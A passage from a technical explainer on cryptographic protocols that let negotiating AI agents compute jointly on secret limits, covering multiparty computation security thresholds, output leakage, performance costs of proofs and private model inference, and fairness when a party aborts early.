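Neither design, in this simple form, is safe against a malicious party. The buyer could make both public keys with matching private keys and open both messages in every transfer. It could then run the circuit on any limit and search for the seller's floor. The seller could encrypt a different circuit, such as one that outputs the first digit of the buyer's limit. The buyer would not notice, because it would see only random-looking keys.

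Goldreich and colleagues found a general remedy in 1987: require a zero-knowledge proof with every message. Each party first commits to its input. The group then deals each party random bits that only that party can read, because a party that picked its own could choose bits that help it cheat. The input, the random bits and the earlier messages together determine what the party should send next. The claim that a message follows the protocol is therefore an NP statement, with the input and the random bits as the witness, and every NP statement has a zero-knowledge proof. A buyer that made two usable public keys could not give this proof, because its second key would not be the one its random bits produce.

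A malicious party can now only follow the protocol or stop. Goldreich and colleagues deal with stopping by having each party split its input and random bits into shares at the start, which only a majority of the parties can combine to rebuild them. If a party drops out, the others rebuild its data and compute its messages. This keeps the computation going but reveals the missing party's input to the others. They cannot tell sabotage from a crash, so an agent whose connection fails during the computation could also have its input revealed.

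### How many cheats a protocol can tolerate

A method that Shamir published in 1979 lets parties share a secret so that a majority of them can rebuild it. Suppose three parties share the number 12 so that any two can recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, say 5, and hands out the heights of the line 12 + 5x at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 17, 22 and 27. Any two shares determine the line, and its height at x = 0 is the secret. A single share is compatible with every possible secret. The dealer can protect the secret from t parties that pool their shares by using a random polynomial of degree t instead of a line.

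Multiplying two lines gives a curve of degree 2, which three points determine. If the parties also share 7 on the line 7 + 3x, their shares are 10, 13 and 16, and each party can multiply its two shares to get 170, 286 or 432. The height of the curve at x = 0 is 3 × 170 − 3 × 286 + 432 = 84, the correct product. To avoid announcing these numbers, each party shares its own result on a new line, and the parties apply the formula to the new shares. If the original shares lie on curves of degree t, the product takes 2t + 1 points to determine, so there must be at least 2t + 1 parties, which means that more than half of them are honest.

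Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson (1988) used this method in *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation*. It needs only private channels between the parties to keep inputs secret from any semi-honest minority, and it doesn't assume that any problem is hard to compute. The paper was an extended abstract, and Asharov and Lindell (2011) supplied the details in *A Full Proof of the BGW Protocol for Perfectly-Secure Multiparty Computation*.

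Malicious parties can also report false shares. If three parties report 17, 22 and 30, any two of the points define a line, and nobody can tell which share is false. If a fourth party reports the correct share, 32, the group can tell that 30 is false, because only the line 12 + 5x passes through three of the four points. In general, 3t + 1 parties can correct t false shares, so the protocol by Ben-Or and colleagues could tolerate malicious parties that made up less than a third of the group. Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård reached the same limit independently in *Multiparty Unconditionally Secure Protocols*, also in 1988. They used zero-knowledge proofs to detect false shares, which leaves a tiny chance of error.

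*Verifiable Secret Sharing and Multiparty Protocols with Honest Majority* (Rabin and Ben-Or, 1989) raised the limit from a third to a half by attaching a tag to each share. The dealer gives the holder of a share s a random number y, and gives the party that will check the share two numbers, b and c, where c = s + by. If s = 17, y = 30 and b = 4, then c is 137, or 36 modulo 101. To pass off 18 as its share, the holder must find a new y that fits the equation, but it doesn't know b, so it has one chance in 100. Real systems use a prime far larger than 101, which makes the chance far smaller.

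This protocol also needs a broadcast channel, which guarantees that everyone receives the same message. *Efficient Multiparty Computations with Dishonest Minority* (Cramer, Damgård, Dziembowski and colleagues, 1998) showed that one of the protocol's components was not secure against an adversary that chooses whom to corrupt while the protocol runs. It also gave secure and faster replacements, so the limit of one half still holds.

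The table lists these results. Public-key encryption relies on trapdoor functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret.

| Result | Corrupt parties tolerated | Assumptions | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao, 1986 | One of two, semi-honest | Factoring large numbers is hard | Both parties get it |
| Goldreich and colleagues, 1987 | Any number, semi-honest | Trapdoor functions | Everyone gets it |
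| Goldreich and colleagues, 1987 | Fewer than half, malicious | Trapdoor functions | Guaranteed once the parties have shared their inputs |
| Goldreich and colleagues, version without an honest majority | Any number, malicious | Trapdoor functions | Cheats can stop the protocol and deny it to the others |
| Ben-Or and colleagues, 1988 | Fewer than half, semi-honest | Private channels | Everyone gets it, with no error |
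| Ben-Or and colleagues, 1988 | Fewer than a third, malicious | Private channels | Guaranteed, with no error |
| Chaum and colleagues, 1988 | Fewer than a third, malicious | Private channels that identify the sender | Guaranteed, except with tiny probability |
| Rabin and Ben-Or, 1989 | Fewer than half, malicious | Private channels and broadcast | Guaranteed, except with tiny probability |

Private channels alone are not enough for a buyer and a seller. Ben-Or and colleagues observed that two players cannot privately compute even the OR of two bits without cryptography, and the same is true of AND. In the test of willingness, a party that answers no must learn nothing, so it must see the same conversation whatever the other party answers. Each party chooses its messages from its own answer and the conversation so far. If both answers are no and changing either one alone to yes would not affect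 the conversation, then changing both would not affect it either, and the parties could never find out that they had both said yes. Oblivious transfer avoids this problem because it only has to be secure against parties with limited computing power. A buyer with unlimited power could open both messages.

The two agents therefore have to assume that some mathematical problem is hard to solve. They also have to accept that a cheating agent can learn the result and quit before the other learns it, because no protocol can guarantee fairness for every function without an honest majority. Alternatively, they can send shares of their numbers to three outside servers and trust that at least two are honest, much as Danish sugar-beet farmers did in an auction in 2008.

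### What the output reveals

All these protocols keep the inputs secret except for what the output implies, and some outputs can reveal every input. Goldreich and colleagues note that if the agreed function publishes all the inputs, the privacy condition is met automatically. How much a more useful function reveals depends on who sees the result and what they already know. From the total of 39, Firm 1 learns only that the other two firms' numbers add up to 27. But if Firms 1 and 2 share their numbers, they can work out that Firm 3 has 20, just as either party to a two-party sum can work out the other's number.

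In the test of willingness, only a party that answers yes learns the other's answer, so a party with no intention of cooperating could say yes out of curiosity. The zero-knowledge proofs do not prevent this, because a party can give a false answer and still follow the protocol.

Repeating the protocol makes this much worse. Suppose the seller's floor could be any whole number from 0 to 127. A buyer that enters limits of 63, 95, 79, 87, 83, 81 and 80 gets the answers no, yes, no, yes, yes, yes and yes, and learns that the floor is 80. Since k yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 2ᵏ possibilities, 20 answers are enough to find one price among a million.

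One remedy is to make the output coarser. Cramer, Damgård and Nielsen give the example of an election that announces only which of two candidates won, not the number of votes. This hides more, but voters can't see how close the result was. In a sale at the midpoint of the two limits, the protocol could round the price to the nearest 10. A buyer that entered 100 and received a price of 90 would know only that the seller's floor is between about 70 and 90. But rounding can prevent a sale. If the buyer's limit is 84 and the seller's floor is 82, the midpoint of 83 rounds to 80, which the seller would refuse. Announcing only whether a deal is possible avoids that problem, but the agents still have to bargain over the price, and their offers can reveal their limits.

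The seller can also allow each buyer only one run, or make the buyer commit to a limit and prove in zero knowledge that every run uses it. Either restriction prevents an honest buyer from raising its limit when it learns that the item is worth more. Both require reliable identities, because a buyer that can send ten agents under different names gets ten attempts. Making every yes a binding purchase is not enough, because a buyer could start at 60 and go up by 1 at a time until it bought the item at 80, which would give it the whole gain.

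Adding noise makes each answer less informative. The protocol could reverse its answer with probability 1/4, using random bits that neither agent knows. Any answer is then at most three times as likely with one floor as with another, so it can shift the buyer's odds between two floors by a factor of at most 3. Differential privacy, a widely used standard for publishing statistics, limits leaks in the same way. But these factors multiply, and ten answers could shift the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, so noise works only with a limit on the number of runs. A quarter of the answers would also be wrong, so the agents would miss some good deals and be told of others that don't exist. Noise is better suited to totals over thousands of people, where enough noise to hide one person's data hardly changes the result.

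## What proofs and joint computations cost

In principle, agents can prove any claim that can be expressed as a circuit, and they can jointly compute any function. Whether they can do so during a negotiation depends on the time, bandwidth and memory required. The prover needs time to generate a proof, the verifier needs time to check it, and longer proofs take longer to send. In a joint computation, the parties exchange data in rounds and must wait for one another's messages in each round. Either method can also run out of memory.

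### Rounds and bytes

Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, estimate the running time of a joint computation as

T = C + 2B/W + R × L

where C is the time spent computing, B is the number of bytes each party sends, W is the capacity of the connection, R is the number of rounds and L is the time that a message and its reply take. The 2 covers both directions.

Suppose two agents on different continents have a connection of 1 gigabit per second, and a message and its reply take 0.1 seconds. They compare two secret-shared 32-bit numbers using 32 AND gates, evaluated one after another. If they prepared multiplication triples in advance, each agent sends only 64 bits, which takes well under a microsecond, but the 32 rounds of communication take 3.2 seconds. More bandwidth would not reduce this delay, but a circuit that compares all the bits at once and then combines the results in pairs takes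 only six rounds, or 0.6 seconds.

For a large garbled circuit, sending the data takes much longer than the delay from communication rounds. Each key is usually 16 bytes long, and a widely used refinement shrinks the encrypted table of an AND gate from four entries to two, or 32 bytes. A circuit with a billion AND gates therefore takes up 32 gigabytes. Sending it at one gigabit per second takes 256 seconds, while three rounds of 0.1 seconds each add 0.3 seconds.

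### Proving a simple claim

In August 2026, Gopalakrishna timed Bulletproofs on one virtual processor with 4 gigabytes of memory:

| Binary digits | Proof size | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 480 bytes | 1.9 ms | 0.42 ms |
| 16 | 544 bytes | 3.3 ms | 0.62 ms |
| 32 | 608 bytes | 6.2 ms | 1.02 ms |
| 64 | 672 bytes | 11.5 ms | 1.78 ms |

Each row covers one range statement, which says that a committed number has at most that many digits. A limit check needs two of these statements, one for the amount and one for the unused part of the limit. With 32 digits, the check should therefore take about 12 milliseconds to prove, rather than the 6.2 Gopalakrishna gives. That is still within the 10 to 50 milliseconds he allows for a step in which an agent calls a tool, and easily within the 0.1 to 1 second for handing a task to another agent.

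For 32 digits, the digit-by-digit proof from the section on zero-knowledge proofs takes 749 milliseconds to make and 766 to check. It is slower than the fast version partly because Gopalakrishna wrote it in Python, so that people could audit it easily, and took the fast version from a library in Rust, which runs much faster than Python.

An agent can also combine several statements in one proof. For 16 statements about 64-digit numbers, the combined proof is 928 bytes, compared with 10,752 for separate proofs, and takes 13.7 milliseconds to check instead of 28.5. Making it takes about 173 milliseconds, only slightly less than making the proofs separately, so combining them mostly reduces checking time and the amount of data sent.

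These times come from a single run, but another system's times are fairly close. *Context-Binding Gaps in Stateful Zero-Knowledge Proximity Proofs* (2026) tests proofs that a user is near a given place. It reports typical proving times of 31 and 83 milliseconds on two desktop computers and 194 to 280 milliseconds in phone browsers. The first proof on a phone took up to 718 milliseconds. Verification took about 9 milliseconds on the desktops.

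### Proving that a program ran correctly

A prover using a zero-knowledge virtual machine has to prove every instruction a program runs. In *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance*, Gassmann, Chaliasos and colleagues (2025) tested two of these machines, RISC Zero and SP1, on 58 programs, using a high-end consumer graphics card. Proving took seconds to hours for work that an ordinary processor does in milliseconds, even after the researchers shrank the inputs of several programs to make proving feasible.

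Standard compiler optimizations, which rewrite a program to run faster, cut proving time by about half on average, but some increase it. Replacing a division with a series of simpler steps made one program 3.5 times as fast on an ordinary processor, but RISC Zero took 40 percent longer to prove it, because most instructions take about the same time to prove. Zero-knowledge virtual machines like RISC Zero also have to emulate arithmetic with decimals, which makes it extremely slow.

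More hardware makes proving much faster. Ethereum, a public blockchain, adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *zkevm security foundations* (2025), the time to prove a block fell from 16 minutes to 16 seconds within a year, and the cost fell 45-fold. On the target hardware, provers could prove 99 percent of blocks in under 10 seconds. The foundation's *realtime proving* (2025) defines that hardware as a system that costs up to $100,000 and draws up to 10 kilowatts, about as much as a house can supply. Many of the provers still relied on unproven mathematical conjectures for their security.

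The output of AI models is even harder to prove. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) cites a specialised prover that needs 58.8 seconds on a data-centre processor to prove one token (a word or part of a word) from a model with 400 billion parameters.

### Joint computation with two, three or more parties

Three servers can compute on shares very quickly if at most one is corrupt and that one is semi-honest. *High-Throughput Secure Multiparty Computation with an Honest Majority in Various Network Settings* (2022) reports 44.49 billion AND gates per second on a 25-gigabit network, or more than a billion multiplications of 32-bit numbers. At one AND gate per bit, the AND-gate rate would allow about 1.4 billion comparisons of 32-bit numbers per second. The servers reach these rates by running many gates in parallel, so a single comparison would still have to wait for its rounds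 of communication. Protection against malicious parties reduces throughput. The best earlier results reported in the paper were 7 billion gates per second for semi-honest parties and 1.15 billion for malicious ones.

Two agents using a garbled circuit are much slower than this. At 32 bytes per AND gate, the same 25-gigabit connection carries at most 98 million gates per second, enough for about 3 million comparisons, even if the computing takes no time. Agents comparing only one limit with one floor would not notice the difference.

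Most secure computation protocols for neural networks support at most four parties, according to *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents a protocol for larger groups that reduces communication by hiding several secrets in one polynomial. Compared with an earlier protocol for large groups, it sends up to 11.2 times less data while the network runs and is up to 2.6 times as fast. It also handled an image-recognition network on which the earlier protocol ran out of memory. However, it tolerates fewer corrupt parties. With 11 parties, ordinary sharing can protect a secret from any five that pool their shares, but packing three secrets together reduces that number to three.

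### Running a language model on secret inputs

Suppose a buyer and a seller want a language model to read their private instructions and propose a deal. They could split their texts into shares and send the shares to servers that run the model without seeing either text.

Most of the work in an ordinary language model consists of multiplying lists of numbers by the model's weights. If the weights are public, each server can multiply its own shares by them without sending any messages. Other steps are much harder on shares. One is softmax, which turns scores for the relevance of each word into proportions that add up to 1. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, it works like this:

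1. Subtract the highest score from each, which gives 0, −1 and −2.
2. Raise e, about 2.718, to each of these powers, which gives 1, 0.37 and 0.14.
3. Divide each result by their total, 1.50, which gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Finding the highest score takes comparisons, which need many AND gates. Addition and multiplication can't produce an exact power of e, so the servers approximate it, often with a different formula for each range of values. They have to select the right formula without learning which range the value is in. Division needs another approximation. The servers also have to round after multiplications to keep the numbers from growing, and rounding hidden numbers takes further comparisons.

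For a text of 128 tokens, the servers compute about 2.4 million powers of e to run BERT-base, a small model that developers mainly use to classify text. The model has 12 layers with 12 sets of scores each, and each set has 128 × 128 scores.

PUMA, a three-party system from 2023, showed that secure multiparty computation could run a model with 7 billion parameters. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports that PUMA takes about five minutes per token, whereas running a model in an enclave adds less than 7 percent to the normal time.

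Ma and colleagues use a faster method called function secret sharing. For each hidden number x, a dealer gives the two servers shares of a random mask r and a key each. The servers reveal x + r, which looks random. Each then uses its key to compute its share of the answer to a question such as "is x below 5?", without further messages. The method also speeds up softmax, which took 160 milliseconds on BERT-base, compared with 356 for the best earlier system of this kind. Finding the highest score became the slowest part of softmax.

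The table shows what recent systems achieve. A pass is one run of the model, which produces one token or one classification. *MOAI* (2026) uses homomorphic encryption, which lets one server compute on encrypted data without exchanging messages during the computation.

| System | Model | Input | Parties | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | BERT-base | 128 tokens | Two semi-honest servers and a dealer | One GPU per server | 1.15 seconds per pass, with 13.7 GB of keys |
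| Ma and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | 64 tokens | Same | Same | 8.9 seconds per pass, with 134 GB of keys |
| Ma and colleagues | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 64 tokens | Same | Same | 10.6 seconds per pass, with 160 GB of keys |
| *MOAI* | BERT, 12 layers | Up to 128 tokens | A client and one server | GPU | 2.36 minutes per input, averaged over 256 inputs |

The times Ma and colleagues report leave out the dealer's work, and the servers need fresh keys for every pass. Sending these keys, which total 134 gigabytes, over a 10-gigabit connection takes 107 seconds, 12 times as long as the pass itself. The dealer must also be trustworthy, because it knows the masks and could uncover the texts with either server's help.

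Distance between the servers adds another delay. Ma and colleagues project that BERT-base would take 3.36 seconds on a local network and 9.94 seconds on a wider one where a message and its reply take 4 milliseconds. Their formula and these figures imply about 1,100 rounds of communication. If the servers were on different continents and each round took 0.1 seconds, they would spend almost two minutes waiting for messages.

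PUMA's reported time is more than 30 times as long as the 2026 time, but the two aren't directly comparable because PUMA has no dealer and its time covers the whole computation. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) examined 62 systems and found that only one of the 1,891 pairs had directly comparable published results. Better cryptography contributed to the gains in 49 of the papers, but always alongside another change, such as a simplified model or different hardware.

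Of the 62 systems, 55 assume semi-honest parties and only four protect against malicious ones. This is a serious gap for agents that don't trust each other or the servers. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) estimates that a dealer would have to send 21.8 to 563 gigabytes per query to protect four tested models against a malicious server. The paper's design avoids these transfers by generating the keys in trusted hardware modules, so the parties have to trust the hardware instead of the dealer. On a local network, the design is 4.3 to 6.1 times as fast as an earlier semi-honest system.

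Model size is another limit. Das and colleagues found that the largest model with conventional cryptographic protection has stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024, while public models have passed a trillion. They project that a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 27 minutes per token with PUMA's method, or about 115 seconds per token with function secret sharing, which would also require 1.4 terabytes of keys. An unprotected model of that size takes tens of milliseconds per token.

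The task is much easier if only one party has a secret. In the system that Merbaum and colleagues built, a client adds a mask to its data, lets a server multiply the result by the model's public weights, and removes the mask's effect from the answer. The client does the softmax and similar steps itself, on unmasked numbers. With a 72-billion-parameter model, the client's work took 19 to 27 milliseconds per token, not counting the time to prepare the masks, but the client was a powerful processor right next to the server. This design also doesn't solve the buyer and seller's problem, because whoever acted as the client would see both texts.

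An agent also can't adopt such protection alone. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 defences for commercial language models and found that every cryptographic or hardware method that protects customers from the provider requires the provider's cooperation.

### What fits into a live exchange

In the table, a task is live if it takes up to about 10 seconds, and an overnight job if it takes up to 12 hours. The times are estimates from the figures above. The estimates for language models assume semi-honest servers and a 10-gigabit connection for the keys.

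| Task | Estimated cost | Fits |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that an amount is within a limit | 12 ms to prove, 2 ms to check | Live exchange |
| Prove 16 range statements together | 0.2 seconds | Live exchange |
| Compare two secret numbers across continents | 0.6 to 3.2 seconds | Live exchange |
| Classify a short text with BERT-base on two nearby servers | 3.4 seconds, plus 13.7 GB of keys | Live exchange, if the keys arrive beforehand |
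| Prove that an ordinary program ran correctly | Seconds to hours | Live exchange for the smallest programs, overnight job for many others |
| Run a garbled circuit with a billion AND gates | More than 4 minutes at 1 gigabit per second | Overnight job |
| Classify 256 encrypted texts with BERT on one server | 10 hours | Overnight job |
| Write a 100-token answer with a 7-billion-parameter model | At least 15 minutes, plus 3 hours to deliver the keys | Overnight job |
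| Write a 500-token proposal with a 70-billion-parameter model | 16 hours plus 700 terabytes of keys, or 9 days with PUMA's method | Neither |

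## Aborting early, fairness and self-interested participants

One party to a joint computation usually gets the result before the other, even when the computation takes less than a second. In the garbled-circuit comparison, the buyer's agent could read the answer and leave without telling the seller. Leaving early does more damage when the output is a price. Suppose the agents compute the midpoint of the buyer's limit of 100 and the seller's floor of 80, and the buyer's agent disconnects as soon as it sees 90. It can now work out the seller's floor and ask a rival seller to beat 90. The seller knows only that the connection failed, which may have been an accident.

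A protocol is fair if either every party gets its output or none does. Cryptographers compare protocols with two versions of the trusted party P, as Gordon, Hazay and colleagues (2008) explain in *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation*. Under "security with complete fairness", P gives everyone their results. Under "security with abort", a cheating party can take its result and leave the others without theirs. The weaker version is the usual standard when half or more of the parties may cheat, as in any deal between two agents. Attaching a zero-knowledge proof to every message doesn't ensure fairness, because a party that quits sends no message.

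### Why two parties cannot toss a fair coin

The problem arises even when nobody has a secret input. In the coin toss by telephone, Alice sends her choice in a locked box, Bob announces his, and Alice then hands over the key. Alice knows the result first, and if she dislikes it, she can withhold the key. If Bob then decides the result by tossing a coin of his own, Alice gets the result she wants with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2, or 75 percent.

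More rounds can reduce this advantage but not remove it. *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) proved that in any protocol with r rounds where honest parties always agree on the result, one of the parties can move the other's coin away from 50–50 by at least 1/(8r + 2). That minimum is about 1.2 percentage points with ten rounds and 0.12 with a hundred.

An honest party has to output a bit even if the other party disappears. The proof uses the fallback this gives each party at every moment, which is the bit it would output if no more messages came. Suppose there are ten rounds, and in each one Alice sends a message and Bob replies.

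1. Before the first message, the two fallbacks are independent. If each is heads half of the time, they agree half of the time.
2. After the last message, the fallbacks are the final results, which always agree.
3. Each message changes only the recipient's fallback. The 20 messages together raise the rate of agreement from 50 to 100 percent, so at least one of them raises it by 2.5 points or more.
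4. Suppose Alice sends that message. If she wants heads, she follows the protocol up to that point and looks at her own fallback. If it is heads, she sends the message, which makes Bob's fallback more likely to match hers, and then quits. If it is tails, she quits without sending it. If she wants tails, she does the opposite.

Alice's biases from these two strategies add up to the increase of 2.5 points, so at least one is 1.25 points or more. If the first fallbacks are not 50–50, a party can bias the coin by quitting at once, and allowing for this gives Cleve's slightly lower figure. Alice only has to run the protocol honestly and choose when to stop, so stronger cryptography would not prevent the attack.

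Cleve also described a protocol that limits the bias by taking the majority of many coins. Bob commits to r random bits. In each round, Alice sends a random bit and Bob opens one of his, and the two bits make one coin. If Bob stops, Alice fills in the missing bits at random. Bob sees each coin just before Alice does, so he can cancel one he dislikes by stopping, but one coin changes the majority only if the others are evenly split. With 101 coins, the other 100 split evenly about 8 percent of the time. The bias is therefore of order 1/√r. Cryptographers have since found two-party protocols with a bias of order 1/r, which is as good as Cleve's theorem allows.

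The theorem extends to larger groups in which half of the members may cheat. Cleve splits the group in half and treats each half as one party. According to *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority* by Beimel, Omri and Orlov, the best known protocols for more than two decades had a bias of t/√r, where t is the number of cheating members.

If two agents could compute a midpoint price with complete fairness, they could also toss a fair coin. The buyer would enter 100 or 101 at random, and the seller 80 or 81. The price would be 90, 90.5 or 91, and the agents could count a whole number as heads and anything else as tails. If a cheat entered a number that prevented a sale, the other agent could toss its own coin. Either way, an honest agent would get heads half of the time. Cleve's theorem rules out such a coin toss, so two agents cannot compute a midpoint price with complete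 fairness.

### Complete fairness for some questions

Gordon and colleagues showed that two parties can fairly compute AND, OR and Yao's comparison of two fortunes, as long as the number of possible inputs is small. For two decades before that, cryptographers had wrongly taken Cleve's theorem to mean that two parties could compute nothing interesting fairly.

Suppose prices are whole numbers from 1 to 127, the seller's floor is 80 and the buyer's limit is 100. The agents want to know whether the limit is higher than the floor. They first run an ordinary protocol that produces a list of 127 hidden entries for each agent. Each list has the answer at the entry matching that agent's price, which is 80 for the seller and 100 for the buyer, and all the other entries are blank. Each entry is split into shares so that neither agent can read its list alone, and tags expose any forged shares. The agents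 then help each other open the lists, one entry at a time. If one agent quits, the other keeps the answer if it already has it. Otherwise, it takes the position of the last entry it helped the quitter open as the quitter's price and works out the answer itself.

If the buyer's limit is 100 and the seller's floor is 80, the answer is yes, and the seller learns it first, at entry 80. If the seller then quits, the buyer assumes a floor of 80 and also gets yes. Waiting a little longer doesn't help the seller, because the buyer gets yes for any assumed floor below 100. If the buyer's limit is 60 instead, the answer is no, and the buyer learns it first, at entry 60. If the buyer then quits before entry 80, the seller assumes a limit between 60 and 80 and correctly gets no. An agent that quits before learning anything has in effect entered a different number.

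The number of rounds grows with the number of possible prices. If a message and its reply take 0.1 seconds, opening 127 entries takes about 13 seconds, while opening a million takes 28 hours.

Gordon and colleagues give a second protocol for some functions that, like XOR, could be used to toss a coin if the parties kept to certain inputs. It hides the round in which the true answer first appears. Before that round, each party sees answers computed from its own input and a random substitute for the other's. If a party quits, the other outputs the last answer it saw. A cheating party gains only by quitting in the round when the true answer first appears, and it can't be sure which round that is. In their example, the true answers start in each round with probability 1/5 if they haven't already, and this uncertainty is enough for complete fairness. *Complete Characterization of Fairness in Secure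 Two-Party Computation of Boolean Functions* (Asharov, Beimel and colleagues, 2014) studies exactly which yes-or-no functions two parties can compute fairly. For larger groups, Gordon showed that any number of parties can compute OR fairly and that three can hold a fair vote, however many of them cheat.

### Paying for fairness in other ways

Agents that need a price can settle for partial fairness. With gradual release, the parties reveal their results little by little, so that if one quits, both can finish with a similar amount of work. For example, they could encrypt each party's result with an 80-bit key and reveal both keys one bit at a time. A party that quits with 41 bits when the other has 40 still has to try up to 2³⁹ keys, and the other up to 2⁴⁰. This is fair only if both have similar computing power. If one party has a data centre, it could quit when the remaining search would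 take it a minute but take the other's laptop months. *Efficient and Secure Multi-Party Computation with Faulty Majority and Complete Fairness* (2004) also avoids the impossibility result by letting the protocol depend on how long the adversary can compute.

An honest majority gives full fairness for every function. If the agents hand the computation to three outside servers, the other two can finish even if one quits. But two corrupt servers could read both agents' limits, a privacy risk the agents would not face if they ran the computation between themselves.

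A more efficient arrangement uses a referee, a third party that acts only in disputes. The agents compute shares of the price instead of the price itself. The buyer encrypts its share so that only the referee can open it, and sends it to the seller with a zero-knowledge proof that it is the right share. The seller then reveals its share, and the buyer should do the same. If the buyer disappears, the seller takes the encrypted share to the referee, who opens it and makes sure that the buyer also has the seller's share. Most deals take place without the referee's involvement or knowledge. The agents must trust the referee to be available when they need it, and not to open the buyer's share early as a favour to the seller.

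Agents can also put up deposits. Bentov and Kumaresan (2014), in *How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols*, require a party that quits after getting its output to pay a penalty set in advance. Their building block, called claim-or-refund, is a payment that the recipient can collect only by publishing a particular secret before a deadline. Otherwise, the money returns to the sender. Suppose each agent has a share of the price and the deposit is 50:

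1. The buyer locks up 50, which the seller can collect by publishing both shares before the evening.
2. The seller locks up 50, which the buyer can collect by publishing its own share before noon.
3. The buyer publishes its share and collects the seller's 50. The seller now knows the price.
4. The seller publishes both shares and collects the buyer's 50. Both agents know the price, and neither has lost money.

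If the seller leaves after the third step, it loses 50 to the buyer, which also gets its own deposit back in the evening. If the buyer never publishes its share, nobody learns the price and both get refunds.

In *Secure Multiparty Computations on Bitcoin*, Andrychowicz, Dziembowski and colleagues (2013) carried out the transactions for their lottery and commitment protocols on the real Bitcoin network. In a second 2013 paper, they extended the approach to any function of two parties' inputs, but they had to assume a change to Bitcoin that would make transactions "non-malleable". Without that change, someone could alter a transaction's identifier before the network recorded it, and a refund prepared in advance would no longer match.

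A deposit does not make a protocol fair in the original sense, because the cheat still gets the result and the victim gets only money. The deposit also has to be larger than the benefit of leaving. If the seller could use the price to earn 200 elsewhere, a deposit of 50 would not stop it. Honest agents have to keep money locked up, and they may lose it. *A Denial of Service Attack against Fair Computations using Bitcoin Deposits* (Beekman, 2014) presents an attack that leaves some or all honest parties with a net loss. Any scheme with deadlines has a similar weakness, because an agent whose connection fails at the wrong moment looks the same as one that quit.

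### When everyone follows their own interest

Protocols with penalties rely on parties weighing gains against losses, whereas most of cryptography divides parties into honest and malicious ones. In *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, Halpern and Teague (2004) assumed that every party acts in its own interest. They assumed that each party wants above all to learn the secret and also prefers that as few others as possible learn it.

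*Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) illustrates these assumptions with heirs who hold shares of the location of a buried pot of gold. Suppose there are three heirs, they need all three shares, the gold is worth 60, and everyone who learns the location gets an equal part. The heirs publish their shares at the same moment. One heir's choice then looks like this:

| What the other two do | This heir publishes | This heir withholds |
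|---|---|---|
| Both publish | 20 | 60 |
| At most one publishes | 0 | 0 |

Withholding weakly dominates publishing, meaning it is never worse for an heir and sometimes better. All three heirs reason this way, so nobody publishes and the gold stays in the ground.

Releasing the shares in small pieces over several rounds doesn't help if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to send anything in that round, because the others can't retaliate afterward. The round before it is then effectively the last, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Halpern and Teague proved that cooperation fails in this way in every protocol with a known maximum number of rounds, whether it opens a shared secret or computes a function. All the standard protocols for secure multiparty computation have such a maximum.

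Their solution is to hide which round is the last. A dealer gives the three heirs shares of the secret, and they proceed as follows:

1. Each heir secretly picks a bit, which is 1 with probability α.
2. The heirs exchange masked versions of their bits. Each learns whether the number of 1s is odd, but not who has them.
3. If the number is odd, every heir with a 1 publishes its share.
4. If all three shares appear, everyone knows the secret. If the number of 1s is even and no share appears, or if it is odd and exactly one share appears, the dealer issues fresh shares and the heirs start again. Anything else means that someone has cheated, and everyone stops for good.

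If the number of 1s is odd, either one heir has a 1 or all three do. An heir that should publish therefore doesn't know whether the other two will too. The probability that they will is α²/(α² + (1 − α)²), which is 1/5 when α = 1/3. An heir that withholds its share then gets all the gold with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing, so it expects 12. If it cooperates, it eventually gets 20. With α = 1/2, the probability would be 1/2, and withholding would be worth 30. Withholding is worth less than cooperating if α is below about 0.41.

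A smaller α makes cheating less attractive but slows the protocol, which takes 5/α³ rounds on average, or 135 if α is 1/3. *Pseudo-Equilibria* (2025) points out that the number of rounds also has no upper limit. With α = 1/3, all three heirs have a 1 in one of every 27 attempts on average, so about 2 percent of the time they would still be waiting after 100 attempts.

### Two agents, coalitions and lasting incentives

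*Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited* (Gordon and Katz, 2006) gives such a protocol for two parties, which Halpern and Teague had believed impossible. In each attempt, the dealer shares the real secret with probability β and otherwise shares a value that both parties would recognise as fake once they reconstructed it. Neither party can tell from its own share whether the value is real. Both parties publish their shares at the same time. If the value is fake, they try again, and if either party withholds its share, the other never cooperates again.

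The two agents in the sale can use this method without a dealer, because a joint computation can produce the shares. Suppose a sale at 90 gives the buyer a gain of 10. If the buyer learns the price alone, it can use it to get an offer of 70 from a rival seller, which is a gain of 30. If neither agent learns the price, the buyer gains nothing. A buyer that withholds its share gains 30 with probability β, so cooperation is better if

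10 > β × 30 + (1 − β) × 0,

which means that β must be below 1/3. With β = 1/4, withholding is worth 7.5 on average, and the agents need four attempts on average. The seller has a similar condition, and β has to satisfy both.

The agents must publish their shares at exactly the same time, but one message nearly always arrives first over an ordinary network. If the buyer could wait for the seller's share, it would read the result and never send its own. Commitments don't solve this, because an agent can wait for the other to open its commitment and then refuse to open its own.

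Gordon and Katz considered only one party deviating at a time. Halpern's lecture *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* has a simple example of why this may not be enough. Each player in a group chooses 0 or 1. If everyone chooses 0, everyone gets a payoff of 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two each get a payoff of 2 and the rest get nothing. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium because no single player can gain by switching, but any two players can gain by switching together.

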